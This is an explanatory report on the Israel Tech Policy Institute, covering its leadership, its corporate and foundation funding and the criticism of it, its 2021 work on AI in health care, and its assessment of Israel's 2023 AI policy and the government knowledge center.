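# The Israel Tech Policy Institute: its leadership and its work on AI governance

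## Who founded the institute and who has run it

The Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI) is a small organization in Tel Aviv that works on privacy law and the rules for data and artificial intelligence. It is the Israeli office of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington data policy non-profit supported by companies and foundations, which opened the office in June 2018. Since about 2023 the institute has also used the name FPF-Israel. It publishes legal reviews and policy briefs, some only in Hebrew, and holds workshops and webinars for officials, lawyers and companies.

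The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Launches Israel Tech Policy Institute* announced a think tank that would "provoke, convene and lead policy discussions" and support research on privacy, cybersecurity and the ethical use of technology. Chiavetta reported in *FPF launches Israel Tech Policy Institute* that the institute planned to hold about a dozen events a year and produce white papers, best-practice guides and consumer education. One of the first events was to be a roundtable with 40 companies on the data that cars collect.

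This was FPF's first regional office, and its leaders debated where to put it. Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, gave Chiavetta several reasons for preferring Israel to the more obvious choices of New York or Silicon Valley. Israel had privacy scholars and young companies, such as BigID and Prifender, that sold privacy software. It also had a comprehensive privacy law that the European Union recognises as adequate, so personal data can flow there from Europe without extra safeguards. Polonetsky called the country "in many ways a bridge between the U.S. and Europe". Because the home market is small, Israeli companies sell abroad and have to understand foreign rules. The institute also hoped to work closely with the research offices that large technology companies run in Israel.

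The two people who have done most to shape the institute's work both came from the Privacy Protection Authority, a regulator within Israel's Ministry of Justice. The Authority enforces the Privacy Protection Law of 1981, which also governs databases of personal data, against companies, non-profits and government bodies. In 2024, Amendment 13 to the law gave the Authority much stronger powers.

Polonetsky founded the institute with Omer Tene, an Israeli law professor. Polonetsky has led FPF for most of its existence, and before that he was chief privacy officer at the advertising company DoubleClick and then at AOL. When the institute launched, Tene was vice president and chief knowledge officer of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). (Chiavetta wrote for the IAPP's own news service, so that account of the launch is a friendly one.) Tene had become a partner at the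 law firm Goodwin Procter by July 2022, when the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) published its annual report for 2021. Neither founder seems to have run the office from day to day, and five months after the launch they hired someone to do so.

### Limor Shmerling Magazanik, 2018 to 2022

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) announced Limor Shmerling Magazanik's appointment as managing director on 20 November 2018, in *Limor Shmerling Magazanik Joins Israel Tech Policy Institute as Managing Director* (2018). She was to handle daily operations, direct the policy agenda, and deal with regulators, academics and business leaders. She also became a senior fellow at FPF.

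She had spent the previous ten years at the Privacy Protection Authority, first as director of licensing and inspection and then as director of strategic alliances. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, her duties included administrative enforcement of data protection law over every private and public body in the country, and enforcement of the laws on digital signatures and credit data. Before that she had practised commercial law and managed products in the high-tech industry. Tene said at her appointment that her extensive work with European data protection authorities made her well placed to connect regulators with technology companies. The move also took her from the regulator to an institute partly funded by regulated companies, which is relevant when reading its work from her tenure.

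The institute listed data protection law, the digital economy, privacy technology, smart cities and connected transport as its main projects for 2019. In *The Israel Tech Policy Institute*, a Future of Privacy Forum interview from that spring, Shmerling Magazanik said she also wanted to work on financial technology and on open data for AI development, "especially the safe use of health data" in medical research. Her interest in open data led to the institute's first sustained work on AI, including a workshop with the OECD in January 2021.

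She also said in the interview that Israeli law had no equivalent of several elements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including the right to be forgotten, data portability and stronger enforcement powers. While legislators worked on that, she wanted companies to adopt ethical codes that went further than the law required. This is a reasonable position when legislation is slow, but companies also tend to like it because they write the codes themselves.

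FPF introduced the interview with the claim that Israel had previously lacked a central organisation for thinking about technology policy. That seems slightly exaggerated, since the institute's early partners were already working on the subject. It held its early workshop on Israel's draft cybersecurity law with the Hebrew University's cyber law centre, the Israel Democracy Institute and the National Cyber Directorate, and it discussed a book on online propaganda with the University of Haifa. The institute could add connections to FPF's members and to regulators abroad.

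Her most visible initiative was the Privacy Tech Alliance, which FPF and the institute launched in Tel Aviv on 25 June 2019. Some privacy tech products let an organisation use data while exposing less about individuals, for instance by removing identifying details or by homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. Others help companies comply with the law, for instance by mapping the personal data they hold. The GDPR and California's new privacy act had created a market for both.

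The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Tech Alliance Promotes Innovative Privacy Technologies* (2019) set out four aims:

- define the sector and find out which products privacy and technology chiefs need
- promote the use of such products by governments and companies
- support research, and connect researchers and start-ups with partners and funders
- bring companies together with prospective customers

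Most of this is trade promotion, with some research support. Eleven companies joined the advisory board, including OneTrust, TrustArc and BigID. Polonetsky had named BigID, among other firms, as a reason for coming to Israel. Speakers at the launch included people from Intel, Microsoft, Salesforce and the venture capital firm Pitango. Shmerling Magazanik was to manage the alliance.

It is less clear what became of the alliance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) covers privacy-enhancing technologies at length, including an online repository and a research network that two US government agencies fund, but does not mention the alliance. It may have faded after its manager left, or FPF may have merged it into this later work.

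Shmerling Magazanik left in 2022, as did Sivan Tamir, a specialist in law and bioethics who had been the institute's senior researcher since 2019. According to the institute's biography of her, Shmerling Magazanik next became a visiting scholar at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy. She then joined the staff of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation that sets policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. According to a conference biography, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, by May 2025 she was a senior policy analyst there, and her work covered cooperation between privacy enforcement authorities, the governance of health data, and OECD best practice on AI.

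She is credited on at least one OECD report about AI, *AI, data governance and privacy*. The report matches the OECD's privacy guidelines with its AI principles, principle by principle, reviews national and regional initiatives, and suggests where the two policy communities could cooperate. The acknowledgements list her among six Secretariat staff who led the drafting, and Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris as a major contributor. In a related blog post, the OECD thanks her and several colleagues for help with the writing. These credits don't show which ideas were hers, and the work belongs to the OECD, not the institute.

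Limor Shmerling Magazanik no longer leads the institute, although many biographies still say that she does. The IAPP's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, for example, lists "OECD" and "Policy Analyst" under her name but says in the text below that she is the institute's managing director. The institute's own biography calls her "Former Managing Director" and gives the dates 2018 to 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik* also describes her fellowship in the past tense.

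### Who does the work now

Most of the institute's work falls to one lawyer, Rivki Dvash. She is a part-time senior fellow there, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rivki Dvash*. She spent much of her career at the Ministry of Justice, where she headed the government's freedom of information unit, ran the registration and inspection department, and served as temporary head of the Privacy Protection Authority. She also set up and coordinated a committee that examined Israel's data protection legislation and produced what Israeli lawyers call the Schoffman report. Outside government, she helped found the non-profit Israel Privacy.

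In its review of the year, FPF-Israel (2024) credits Dvash with every review, brief, report and analysis it published. These include a Hebrew paper on the rights of people whose data others hold, a comparison of Amendment 13 with European and Californian law, and a short assessment of Israel's AI policy. The institute also held two webinars on privacy in wartime, which the war had made a pressing subject, though the institute said the public had little patience for it. This is a respectable output for a part-time post, but the institute's recent positions are those of one experienced privacy lawyer rather than those of a research department.

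The other current member of staff is Michal Sinai, who manages operations and digital marketing. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's staff page lists her and Dvash alongside the two founders and the two people who left in 2022, but it lists no current managing director. That alone is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the page is out of date and still has Tene working at the IAPP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Staff* page, which is more recent and has Tene at Goodwin Procter, lists managing directors for Europe and Asia-Pacific but none for Israel. It lists Dvash among the senior fellows and Sinai as digital marketing manager and executive assistant for ITPI.

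FPF does not appear to have appointed a successor in the four years since Shmerling Magazanik left. Polonetsky remains chief executive of FPF, and Alan Raul, a lawyer, has been president of its board since April 2024. Dvash is the institute's public face in Israel but does not have the title of director. FPF's April 2026 annual report suggests that the Israeli office has become a smaller part of the organisation. It gives FPF's offices as Washington, Brussels and Singapore, and includes Israel only in a list headed "Offices & Regions".

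### Who pays, and what critics make of it

FPF operates through a charity called the FPF Education and Innovation Foundation. The foundation's revenue grew from $3.8 million in 2018 to $10.8 million in 2022, then fell to $9.1 million in 2023, with 92 percent of that coming from contributions, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*. Grantable's *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation* lists revenue of $9.9 million and expenses of $14.4 million for 2024. That was the third deficit in a row, and the foundation's total assets fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million over the year. Such deficits might well make an organisation hesitate to hire a new director for a small regional office, though FPF has not given this as a reason.

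The published totals do not separate corporate from foundation money. Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* lists two foundation grants for 2024, $1 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and $475,000 from the Gates Foundation. Together they come to about 15 percent of that year's revenue. Impala's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* reports that government grants supplied less than 5 percent and that no single funder gave half or more. Most of the rest presumably comes from companies.

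The membership rates fit that guess. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) charges $35,000 a year for a seat on its advisory board, $50,000 for the next tier and $100,000 or more for the highest, with a $15,000 rate for start-ups and non-profits. It has more than 220 member organisations, which would bring in about $7.7 million a year if each paid $35,000. Top-tier companies also consult periodically with FPF staff on their internal programmes or product reviews, so FPF advises some of the companies whose practices it writes about.

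Granted AI also lists three State Department awards to FPF under 2025, worth $9.75 million in total. Awards often run over several years, and the entry does not show how much the department has paid. If the money arrives, government will provide a far larger share of FPF's funding than it did in 2024.

Critics objected to FPF's corporate funding from the start. When FPF appeared in 2008, the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, endorsed an argument from the news site Talking Points Memo. It held that companies knew stricter privacy rules were coming and could help keep those rules from burdening them much by funding a group that seemed to be on the right side. Roy Mark (2008), in *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack*, pointed out that the telecoms company AT&T was funding FPF, and suggested that a group campaigning for transparency should first be transparent itself.

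These predictions were about a group that had barely begun. The most detailed evidence on industry money in the privacy field came eight years later, in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google-Funded Speakers Dominate Policy Conferences*. Researchers at the watchdog Campaign for Accountability examined a 2016 privacy conference held by the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices Google's conduct on privacy. They found that 23 of the 41 speakers had funding from Google, directly or through a current or former employer. Of the 19 research papers, 13 had an author with such ties, and only two disclosed them. Tene is on the list, as is a speaker from FPF.

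The count is broad because it does not distinguish between a personal research grant and a post at a university that Google supports. It lists Tene under an affiliation with a Stanford centre. The researchers concede that they cannot know whether the money changed anyone's views. Their case rests on disclosure, and it is strong on that point because an audience cannot take a speaker's funding into account without knowing about it. The wider worry is that company money can determine which experts have the time and the platform to be heard, even if it doesn't change their views.

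In an April 2025 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Ted Cruz asked whether FPF had used federal grants to promote the Biden administration's AI agenda and state laws against AI bias. He also accused FPF of rewriting an old press release after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. His criticism is nearly the opposite of the ACLU's earlier one. The ACLU expected FPF to soften regulation on behalf of companies, while Cruz thinks it has spread regulation that companies would find costly.

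The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) does not appear to have published a direct answer to the criticism of its corporate funding. It says more generally that it provides "independent and objective analysis" and that its board guarantees this. In a notice of new appointments, FPF described the board as drawn from industry, academia and civil society, and credited it with keeping the work "expert-driven and independent". FPF also says that members of its separate advisory board serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions.

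This safeguard is only partly convincing. Three of the four people in that notice had been chief privacy officers at large companies such as Nike, Oracle and IBM, and the fourth had held senior roles at Amazon and Walmart. But the board also includes several law professors, and the 2021 advisory board had people from consumer groups as well as the privacy chiefs of Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta. FPF also names many of its supporters openly, which answers part of Mark's complaint. None of these critics wrote about the Israeli office, and the available summaries of FPF's tax filings list no separate budget for it, so the amount of corporate money that reaches Tel Aviv is unknown.

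## AI in health care: the institute's work in 2021

The Israel Tech Policy Institute's work on AI grew out of its work on health data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it published briefs on the government's digital tracking of infections, on telemedicine and on a national repository for Covid research. In 2021, still led by Shmerling Magazanik, it turned to the medical software that such data makes possible. Sivan Tamir, its bioethics specialist, did most of the writing.

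### The OECD workshop

On 19 and 20 January 2021 the institute, the OECD and Israel's Ministry of Health held an online workshop on applying the fair information practice principles to medical research. Many privacy laws build on these principles, and the OECD included an influential version in its 1980 privacy guidelines. Under them, an organisation limits the data it collects and keeps it accurate and secure. It says in advance what the data is for, and uses it for anything else only with consent or legal authority. It is also open about its practices, lets people see and correct their records, and is accountable for following the principles.

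Machine learning is hard to reconcile with rules that limit what data can be collected and what it can be used for. An algorithm often does better with more data, and it may find patterns that nobody thought to look for. The French Health Data Hub gives researchers access to national health records. In her report on the workshop, *Supporting Health Innovation with Fair Information Practice Principles*, Shmerling Magazanik (2022) writes that a participant asked the hub whether researchers could search the data without a specific question, as AI projects often do. The hub's representatives replied that this would be a problem, because an ethics committee has to check that the data fits the aim of each study. Finland's permit authority had the same difficulty. Shmerling Magazanik expected a "third generation" of privacy rules, written sector by sector, to support research for the public good,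 but she didn't explain how those rules would treat a search with no set question.

Shmerling Magazanik, Tamir and Polonetsky each moderated one of the event's four sessions, and Tene sat on a panel. The other speakers included health officials from France, Finland, Korea and the United States, a representative of European patients, and staff of Intel, Microsoft, Novartis and Janssen. The institute and FPF also supplied a survey of the law in eight countries, which found that all eight let researchers reuse patient data under certain conditions, such as ethical review and the removal of identifying details.

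The main disagreement was over consent. Several speakers wanted the public interest in research to replace consent in more cases, with other safeguards. Some patients in an old dataset have died or moved, and others lack the time to make an informed choice. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which could bias the results. Shmerling Magazanik reported a growing view that people have a moral obligation to take part in low-risk data research, out of solidarity with other patients.

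That argument is stronger for a university than for a company. In a survey that the European Patients' Forum presented, most respondents were happy to share their records for research but worried about insurers and other non-medical companies getting them. Respondents split almost evenly on whether researchers should need explicit consent. A study of attitudes to genetic data in 22 countries also found that people trusted doctors and non-profit researchers more than they trusted companies.

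When planning a national store of Covid data, Israeli officials decided to include everyone who did not opt out and to tell people about this by text message. They excluded industry because they could not draft a standard agreement for collaborations that nobody could yet foresee. Sheba Medical Center, the country's largest hospital, instead opened its own Covid data to 40 groups, some of them corporate, under confidentiality agreements. A team from Intel won the resulting competition with an algorithm that predicted which patients would need ventilation. Sheba built the algorithm into its systems, and according to the report it helped save lives, though the report gives no figures. Shmerling Magazanik and Schwartz (2023) wrote in *Health Sector Innovation Through Data Sharing* that outside researchers could by then get nationwide data through a government platform called Timna.

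The workshop report ends with eight priorities for international work. Six concern conflicting national laws, limits on moving data abroad, the dispute over consent, privacy technology, public trust, and national identity numbers that link a patient's records. The other two are about fairness. Some researchers cannot get data because of demands for payment or shared credit, and some groups of patients are missing from the data.

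The only clear use of the workshop in later policy work was in the OECD's review of its recommendation on health data governance, which member states had adopted in December 2016. The review lists the workshop among the ways the OECD's committees gathered views, and cites Shmerling Magazanik's report. The OECD therefore used the institute's work as evidence, but this doesn't show that the work changed the recommendation.

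### Tamir's three essays

Tamir began with a survey of the field, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Field*, which the institute published in May 2021. It describes tools that flag bleeding in the brain on a scan, predict how a patient will respond to cancer treatment, or warn that an intensive care patient is about to get worse. Most of the essay is a list of ethical concerns. Some are about the software, such as bias and the difficulty of explaining its output. Others are about the medical profession: doctors may lose skills they no longer practise, and few have any training in AI.

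The concern about accountability is probably the hardest. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation that nobody can explain, the patient may not be able to show whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was at fault. Tamir raised this question without answering it. Her firmer proposals were to teach AI and its ethics in medical training, and to tell patients when a doctor uses an AI tool, roughly how it works and what kind of output it gives. She also wanted the older principles of medical ethics, such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm, to apply wherever a tool significantly affects patients. The essay is a useful survey of the problems, but Tamir seldom says which matter most.

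Tamir's essay on old age, *Can Artificial Intelligence mitigate the Long-Term Care crisis?*, apparently dates from the summer of 2021. It starts with the problem that populations are ageing while there are too few care workers and fewer relatives who can help. Sensors and wearable devices can let people stay at home for longer, but they also monitor them continuously and may send data to relatives, doctors and companies without the older person knowing. Tamir held that intrusion can be justified only if it is the least needed to protect someone's health and relieve their loneliness. She asked for informed consent, designs that older people have helped to shape, and insurance cover or reasonable prices.

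Tamir's test case is a heart patient who refuses to wear a monitor. She wrote that others should give the refusal "sufficient respect", while also considering the patient's competence and whether they live alone. She didn't say which consideration should take priority when a competent patient lives alone. Such a patient has the clearest right to refuse a monitor but also the most to gain from one.

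She was more hopeful about companionship. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had a humanoid robot called Nadine play bingo with nursing home residents, and tracked their facial expressions. The residents seemed happier and more attentive than a control group with a human host. But residents can enjoy bingo without becoming less lonely, and novelty may explain part of the effect. The shortage she started from has meanwhile become expensive in Israel. The Israeli news site Davar reports a Bank of Israel estimate that public spending on long-term care benefits could rise from about 0.9 percent of GDP in 2024 to 1.3 percent by 2040.

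In the most substantial of the three essays, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Social Justice* (October 2021), Tamir argued that AI could narrow or widen the health gaps between rich and poor. It can bring care to remote places, but people who struggle with medical information or digital services will find it harder to use. In a 2011 survey of eight European countries, 47 percent of respondents had limited health literacy. Tamir proposed affordable classes in digital skills to help people who struggle, but gave no figures on how well such classes work.

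Her other concern was algorithms that discriminate, and her main example was a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program estimated each patient's medical risk partly from past spending on their care. In an invented example, two patients have equally serious heart disease, but one sees specialists often and runs up bills of $10,000 in a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $4,000. A program that treats spending as a sign of need will rank the first patient higher for extra care, because it treats the second patient's lack of care as a sign of better health. Racial minorities in the United States tend to have worse access to care and to spend less on it, so the program had a significant racial bias.

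Tamir introduced this case straight after a passage on training data that lacks diversity. One of her remedies, collecting data from a wider range of people, addresses that lack of diversity. Developers usually tune a model to make as few errors as possible across all its training data. If only 2 percent of the records come from one group, mistakes about that group hardly affect the total, so the model can serve the group badly and still look accurate. More records from the group would help, but they would not have fixed the American program. It could have predicted everyone's spending perfectly and still been unfair, because spending was the wrong thing to predict. Fixing it required another of Tamir's remedies, rebuilding the algorithm without the misleading measure.

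Her example of knee pain supports the same remedy. Black patients in the United States report more pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays suggest, and the usual grading system comes from a small 1957 study in an English mill town. Researchers trained an algorithm on patients' reports of their pain instead of doctors' grades, and concluded that this could make care fairer.

Adding race to the calculation is riskier. Tamir cited a 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on diagnostic formulas that adjust for race, many of which could direct attention and resources towards white patients. She advised judging each formula separately and with great caution, which seems right. But her examples of unfair algorithms were all American, and she did not discuss which groups Israeli medical data might leave out.

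### Choosing embryos with AI

The institute also held a webinar in Hebrew on 7 June 2021 about AI in fertility treatment. In IVF, an embryologist usually looks at several embryos and picks the one that seems most likely to lead to a pregnancy. Experts often disagree, and the work is slow. The company AiVF presented software that makes this assessment from time-lapse images. According to the institute's *Event Recap* (2021), a human embryologist "simply cannot compete" with the software's speed and accuracy. The company expected IVF to replace natural conception as the routine way to have children.

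The speakers on ethics and law were more cautious. Prospective parents have less control over their choice if nobody can tell them why the software prefers one embryo. Clinics might also move from screening out certain embryos to selecting for desired traits. If the software causes harm, several parties could be liable. Tamir developed the subject in *Artificial intelligence in human reproduction* (2023), an article in *AI and Ethics* that was online by September 2022. She was early to the subject. In *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) still found little published work on it.

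The 2021 claim that humans could not compete with AI now seems promotional. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* (Mrugacz, Mospinek and colleagues, 2025) describes embryologists who still examine embryos under a microscope, with AI as a "powerful assistant" that makes their choices more consistent.

### What Israeli medicine has adopted since

In October 2021 Tamir wrote that AI tools were "on the brink of becoming the highest standard of health". Israeli hospitals and clinics now use several of them routinely. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that Sheba uses software from Aidoc, the company behind Tamir's brain-scan example, to move urgent cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. Another system, Rounds, records consultations and drafts the notes. Clalit, one of the health funds that insure and treat Israelis, has a program that searches patient records every night and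 alerts family doctors to patients who may need a test or a change of treatment.

In February, Waitzman and Abramowitz (2026) wrote in *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel* that the ambulance service Magen David Adom and several hospitals had adopted AI faster than ethical and legal safeguards had developed. Two months later, the Israeli Medical Association published eleven guidelines, which Padova, Dan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Ethics Rules for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. The document takes a position on most of the questions Tamir had raised in May 2021.

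| Tamir's question in 2021 | The association's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does AI support doctors or replace them? | It supports them. Doctors must check that a recommendation suits the particular patient. |
| Who is accountable for harm? | The treating doctor has the final professional responsibility. |
| What should patients know? | Doctors should tell them when AI materially affects a diagnosis or treatment, and in relevant cases get their consent. General consent is enough for routine or administrative uses. |
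| What if nobody can explain the output? | Doctors should prefer tools that offer some explanation. |
| Will doctors lose their skills? | They should keep up their basic clinical skills and avoid depending on AI completely. |

Under the guidelines, a doctor who departs from the advice of an AI tool that has become the professional standard should record the reasons in the patient's file. This is a sensible way to learn from disagreements, but it may push busy doctors to agree with the software, since agreeing requires no note. The association also addresses accountability only as an ethical matter, and The Jerusalem Post notes that Israeli law has not fully settled who is liable when a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system.

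The Israel Medical Association is stricter about data than many speakers at the 2021 workshop were. It wants hospitals at least to inform patients of any use of their records for AI, and it rules out commercial use without informed consent. In *Israel Medical Association's New Ethics Rules for the Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande expects hospitals to pass such demands on to their suppliers.

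Israeli nurses have since addressed the local issues missing from Tamir's essay on fairness. In a Hebrew position paper on AI, the nurses' ethics bureau (2026) warned in June that models may perform badly in Israel if their training data does not reflect the country's mix of languages, cultures and genetic backgrounds. It said women, minorities and people in outlying regions were among those at risk, and asked developers to test their systems on data from the Israeli population.

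There is no sign that the institute influenced either document. The medical association names nine contributors, none from the institute, and does not cite the institute's work. The nurses list their main sources, including the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI, the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. Tamir had drawn on the same WHO guidance in October 2021, so the similarities may come from reading the same sources.

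## Israel's 2023 AI policy: the institute's assessment and what followed

Israel has no general law on AI. Instead, in December 2023, its Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology adopted non-binding principles to guide the regulators of each industry. The Israel Tech Policy Institute responded in early 2024 with a short primer, *Israel's New AI Policy*, which Dvash apparently wrote. The primer supported the government's approach on conditions that can be checked against later events.

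### The decisions behind the policy

The government put the ministry in charge of AI policy in August 2021, through Decision 212. The minister had to appoint a working group that would recommend a national plan within six months. In the same decision, the government took up proposals from the TELEM Forum, a voluntary body through which ministries and agencies pool money for research infrastructure. The forum wanted a national supercomputing center, better software for Hebrew and Arabic, more AI researchers and rules that made AI easier to develop. The government approved 550 million shekels (about $146 million) for the first of two phases.

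Decision 173, of February 2023, authorized up to another 500 million shekels for 2023 to 2026. It also required the ministry to set up a "government knowledge and coordination center" for AI.

The institute compared this funding with the amounts two expert reports recommended in 2020. The National Initiative, a project led from Tel Aviv University with hundreds of volunteers, recommended 10 billion shekels over five years and a dedicated AI administration in the Prime Minister's Office. A TELEM Forum committee recommended 5.26 billion shekels. The institute noted that both figures were more than ten times the sum in the latest decision.

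That is correct, but it leaves out the first phase. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts the two phases together at about a fifth of the committee's figure and a tenth of the Initiative's. The Comptroller, who audits the government, also found that much of the approved money had gone unused.

| Plan or decision | Shekels | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Initiative, 2020 | 10 billion over five years | The government never discussed it. |
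| TELEM committee, 2020 | 5.26 billion over five years | The government approved parts of it, in two phases. |
| Decision 212, 2021 | 550 million for 2021 to 2023 | Agencies had signed agreements for 220 million by the end of 2023. |
| Decision 173, 2023 | Up to 500 million for 2023 to 2026 | The agencies signed their joint agreement only in September 2024. |

The comparison also has little to do with regulation. The institute made it alongside a remark about missing funds for the knowledge center, but more than 90 percent of the first-phase budget was for computing, language software and training. An advisory unit needs lawyers and engineers rather than thousands of processors, so the size of a national programme does not determine whether the unit has enough money.

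### How the policy works

The ministry wrote the policy with the Ministry of Justice and asked the public to comment on a draft in October 2022. It covers only the private sector, and it gives regulators six principles to follow:

- Each regulator deals with AI in its own industry, and acts to meet a concrete need.
- Israeli rules should match those of leading countries as far as possible.
- The strictness of a rule should depend on the risk of the technology and its use.
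- Regulation should develop gradually, with pilots and sandboxes.
- Regulators should prefer soft regulation, such as guidance and voluntary codes, where it is appropriate.
- Experts and affected groups should help to write the rules.

A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sandboxes under the EU's AI Act mainly test products that are nearly ready for sale. Israel wants to start testing while a technology is still in development, so that the regulator can learn about its real risks before writing permanent rules.

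Suppose a bank wants to use AI to decide who gets a loan. The banking supervisor would first ask whether existing rules already cover the likely problems, such as software that rejects reliable borrowers from a particular group. If they don't, the supervisor could look at how Europe regulates credit scoring, run a trial with a few banks, and then issue guidance. The supervisor might reasonably do nothing about software that sorts the bank's post.

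The policy also contains six ethical principles, which the ministries adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. Five concern respect for fundamental rights, equality, transparency, safety, and the responsibility of those who develop, operate or use a system. The other describes responsible use of AI as a way to encourage growth and Israeli leadership in innovation. The institute objected that this was a goal rather than an ethical principle, which seems fair.

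Regulators that each write their own rules may contradict one another, and some may know very little about AI. The knowledge center is meant to solve both problems. It would advise regulators, coordinate their plans, run forums for officials and the public, and represent Israel in international talks on AI rules. A steering committee of senior officials, including the head of the Privacy Protection Authority, would guide it.

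Neither the center nor the committee can make regulators do anything. IAPP's *Proactive caution* points out that all enforcement stays with the existing regulators. It doubts that most of them have the skills to write guidance on AI, let alone enforce it, and names the Privacy Protection Authority as a possible exception. Regulators without specific legal powers over AI might also avoid enforcement altogether.

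### The case for waiting, and a more pessimistic view

The government's main argument against a general AI law is that international rules are still developing and a law is hard to change. Israeli companies could end up complying with a domestic law that conflicts with the rules of their export markets. According to the IAPP article, this matters so much in Israel because high-tech produces 18 percent of GDP and half of all exports. According to the 2022 draft, AI needed no dedicated legislation yet, but the government should revisit the question as the field developed.

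This argument is strongest for exporters. A company that sells diagnostic software in Europe already has to meet European rules, and different Israeli rules would add costs. The argument is much weaker for a system that an Israeli bank or employer uses only on Israelis, because there may be no foreign rules for a domestic law to conflict with.

The IAPP article predicted that the policy would probably have "only a marginal impact" and that contracts with foreign clients would do more to make Israeli companies careful. If so, Israelis affected by software that isn't exported will have the least protection.

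The principle of matching international rules is also consistent with either a general AI law or regulation by sector, because leading countries differ. The EU has a general law, while the Comptroller lists the United States, Britain and Australia as countries that regulate by sector.

### What the institute thought

One explanation the institute gave for the choice of soft regulation was that the government finds it difficult to pass innovative legislation quickly. Its example was the Privacy Protection Law, which governments had been trying to amend since 2011 through a series of narrow changes. Amendment 13 did not pass until August 2024.

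The institute nevertheless accepted that a flexible framework suits a field that changes as fast as AI. But under such a framework, regulators have to learn enough to turn broad principles into useful guidance, companies need some incentive to follow it, and agencies need a way to learn from one another. The institute thought the knowledge center was the right body to organise this, but the center's staffing was "in its infancy" and the government had not allocated the money it needed.

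In December 2023 the government exempted a senior post in charge of AI from the usual competitive tender. The institute took this as a sign of the job's importance, but warned that it also allowed a political appointment.

Its next concern was the public sector, which the policy leaves to a separate committee. This is a serious gap because a customer who distrusts a bank's software can try another bank, but someone who applies for a permit or welfare benefit has to deal with whatever system the state uses.

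Finally, the institute wrote that soft regulation "should not be a long term approach". It said Israel should closely watch other leading economies as they passed AI laws, and pursue legislation of its own. This goes somewhat further than the ethical codes that Shmerling Magazanik had recommended to companies in 2019, and a group that only wanted to spare its corporate funders regulation would be unlikely to call for legislation. But the recommendation is also rather safe, because the institute did not say which uses of AI most needed a law, what the law should require, or how long Israel should wait.

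### The institute at Cyber Week

The institute also discussed AI regulation at Cyber Week, an annual conference at Tel Aviv University. Its first panel on the subject, "AI Governance in the Wake of ChatGPT", apparently took place in June 2023, before the ministry adopted its policy. Marie-Laure Denis, president of the French data protection authority CNIL, gave the keynote, and Polonetsky and Tene also took part. The Future of Privacy Forum brought a delegation of privacy professionals from several countries, who also met Israeli start-ups, regulators and academics.

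A longer event followed on 26 June 2024, with one panel on AI regulation in Israel, the EU, the United States and China, and another on privacy in wartime. Polonetsky moderated the first. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *FPF* (2024) lists his panellists as Chen Bartash-Levanon of the National Cyber Directorate, Amit Ashkenazi, who used to head that directorate's legal department, and Nir Gerson, deputy legal adviser at the Privacy Protection Authority. So all three had experience of applying the law in government. But the panel included nobody from the Ministry of Innovation, which was responsible for the AI policy, or from industry, although the announcement had promised industry voices.

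Dvash moderated the second panel. In its introduction to the panel, the institute said Israel had used AI in the war that began on 7 October 2023 for purposes ranging from identifying casualties and hostages to assisting air and ground forces. The institute asked how to use such technology responsibly when "national interests overshadow individual rights". Avital Sompolinsky, the deputy attorney general for constitutional law, opened the discussion. The other speakers were Sunny Kalev of the Privacy Protection Authority, Noa Diamond of Tel Aviv University's law faculty, and Gadi Evron, who runs the technology company Knostic.

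This subject was unusual for the institute, and useful because the national AI programme leaves defence to other bodies. But no speaker represented the military or the Ministry of Defense, so the panel was better placed to discuss privacy than how the army chooses and checks its AI systems. The institute released a recording but no written account of the discussion.

### Did the knowledge center get its money and staff?

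The ministry did set up the center in early 2024. The State Comptroller of Israel commended it for this that November, in an otherwise severe report. After the change of government at the turn of 2023, the ministry had stopped leading national AI policy and worked only on particular issues. No single body was responsible for the whole programme. The auditors expected agencies to use only about a tenth of the second-phase budget in its first two years.

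Five months later, the Israel Innovation Authority reported that the center "now needs to be reinforced" with more public servants with relevant expertise. Its report also described the forum for regulators and the forum for public consultation as plans, sixteen months after the minister had adopted the policy. The institute's first condition was therefore only partly met by the spring of 2025, because the center existed but the government itself considered it too weak for its job.

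Some regulators appear to have acted anyway. The OECD's online catalogue of national AI policies includes an Israeli initiative on AI in financial services, a guide to sandboxes for regulators, and an expert forum on the safe use of AI. These fit the approach of the 2023 policy, though the catalogue does not show how much they changed what companies do.

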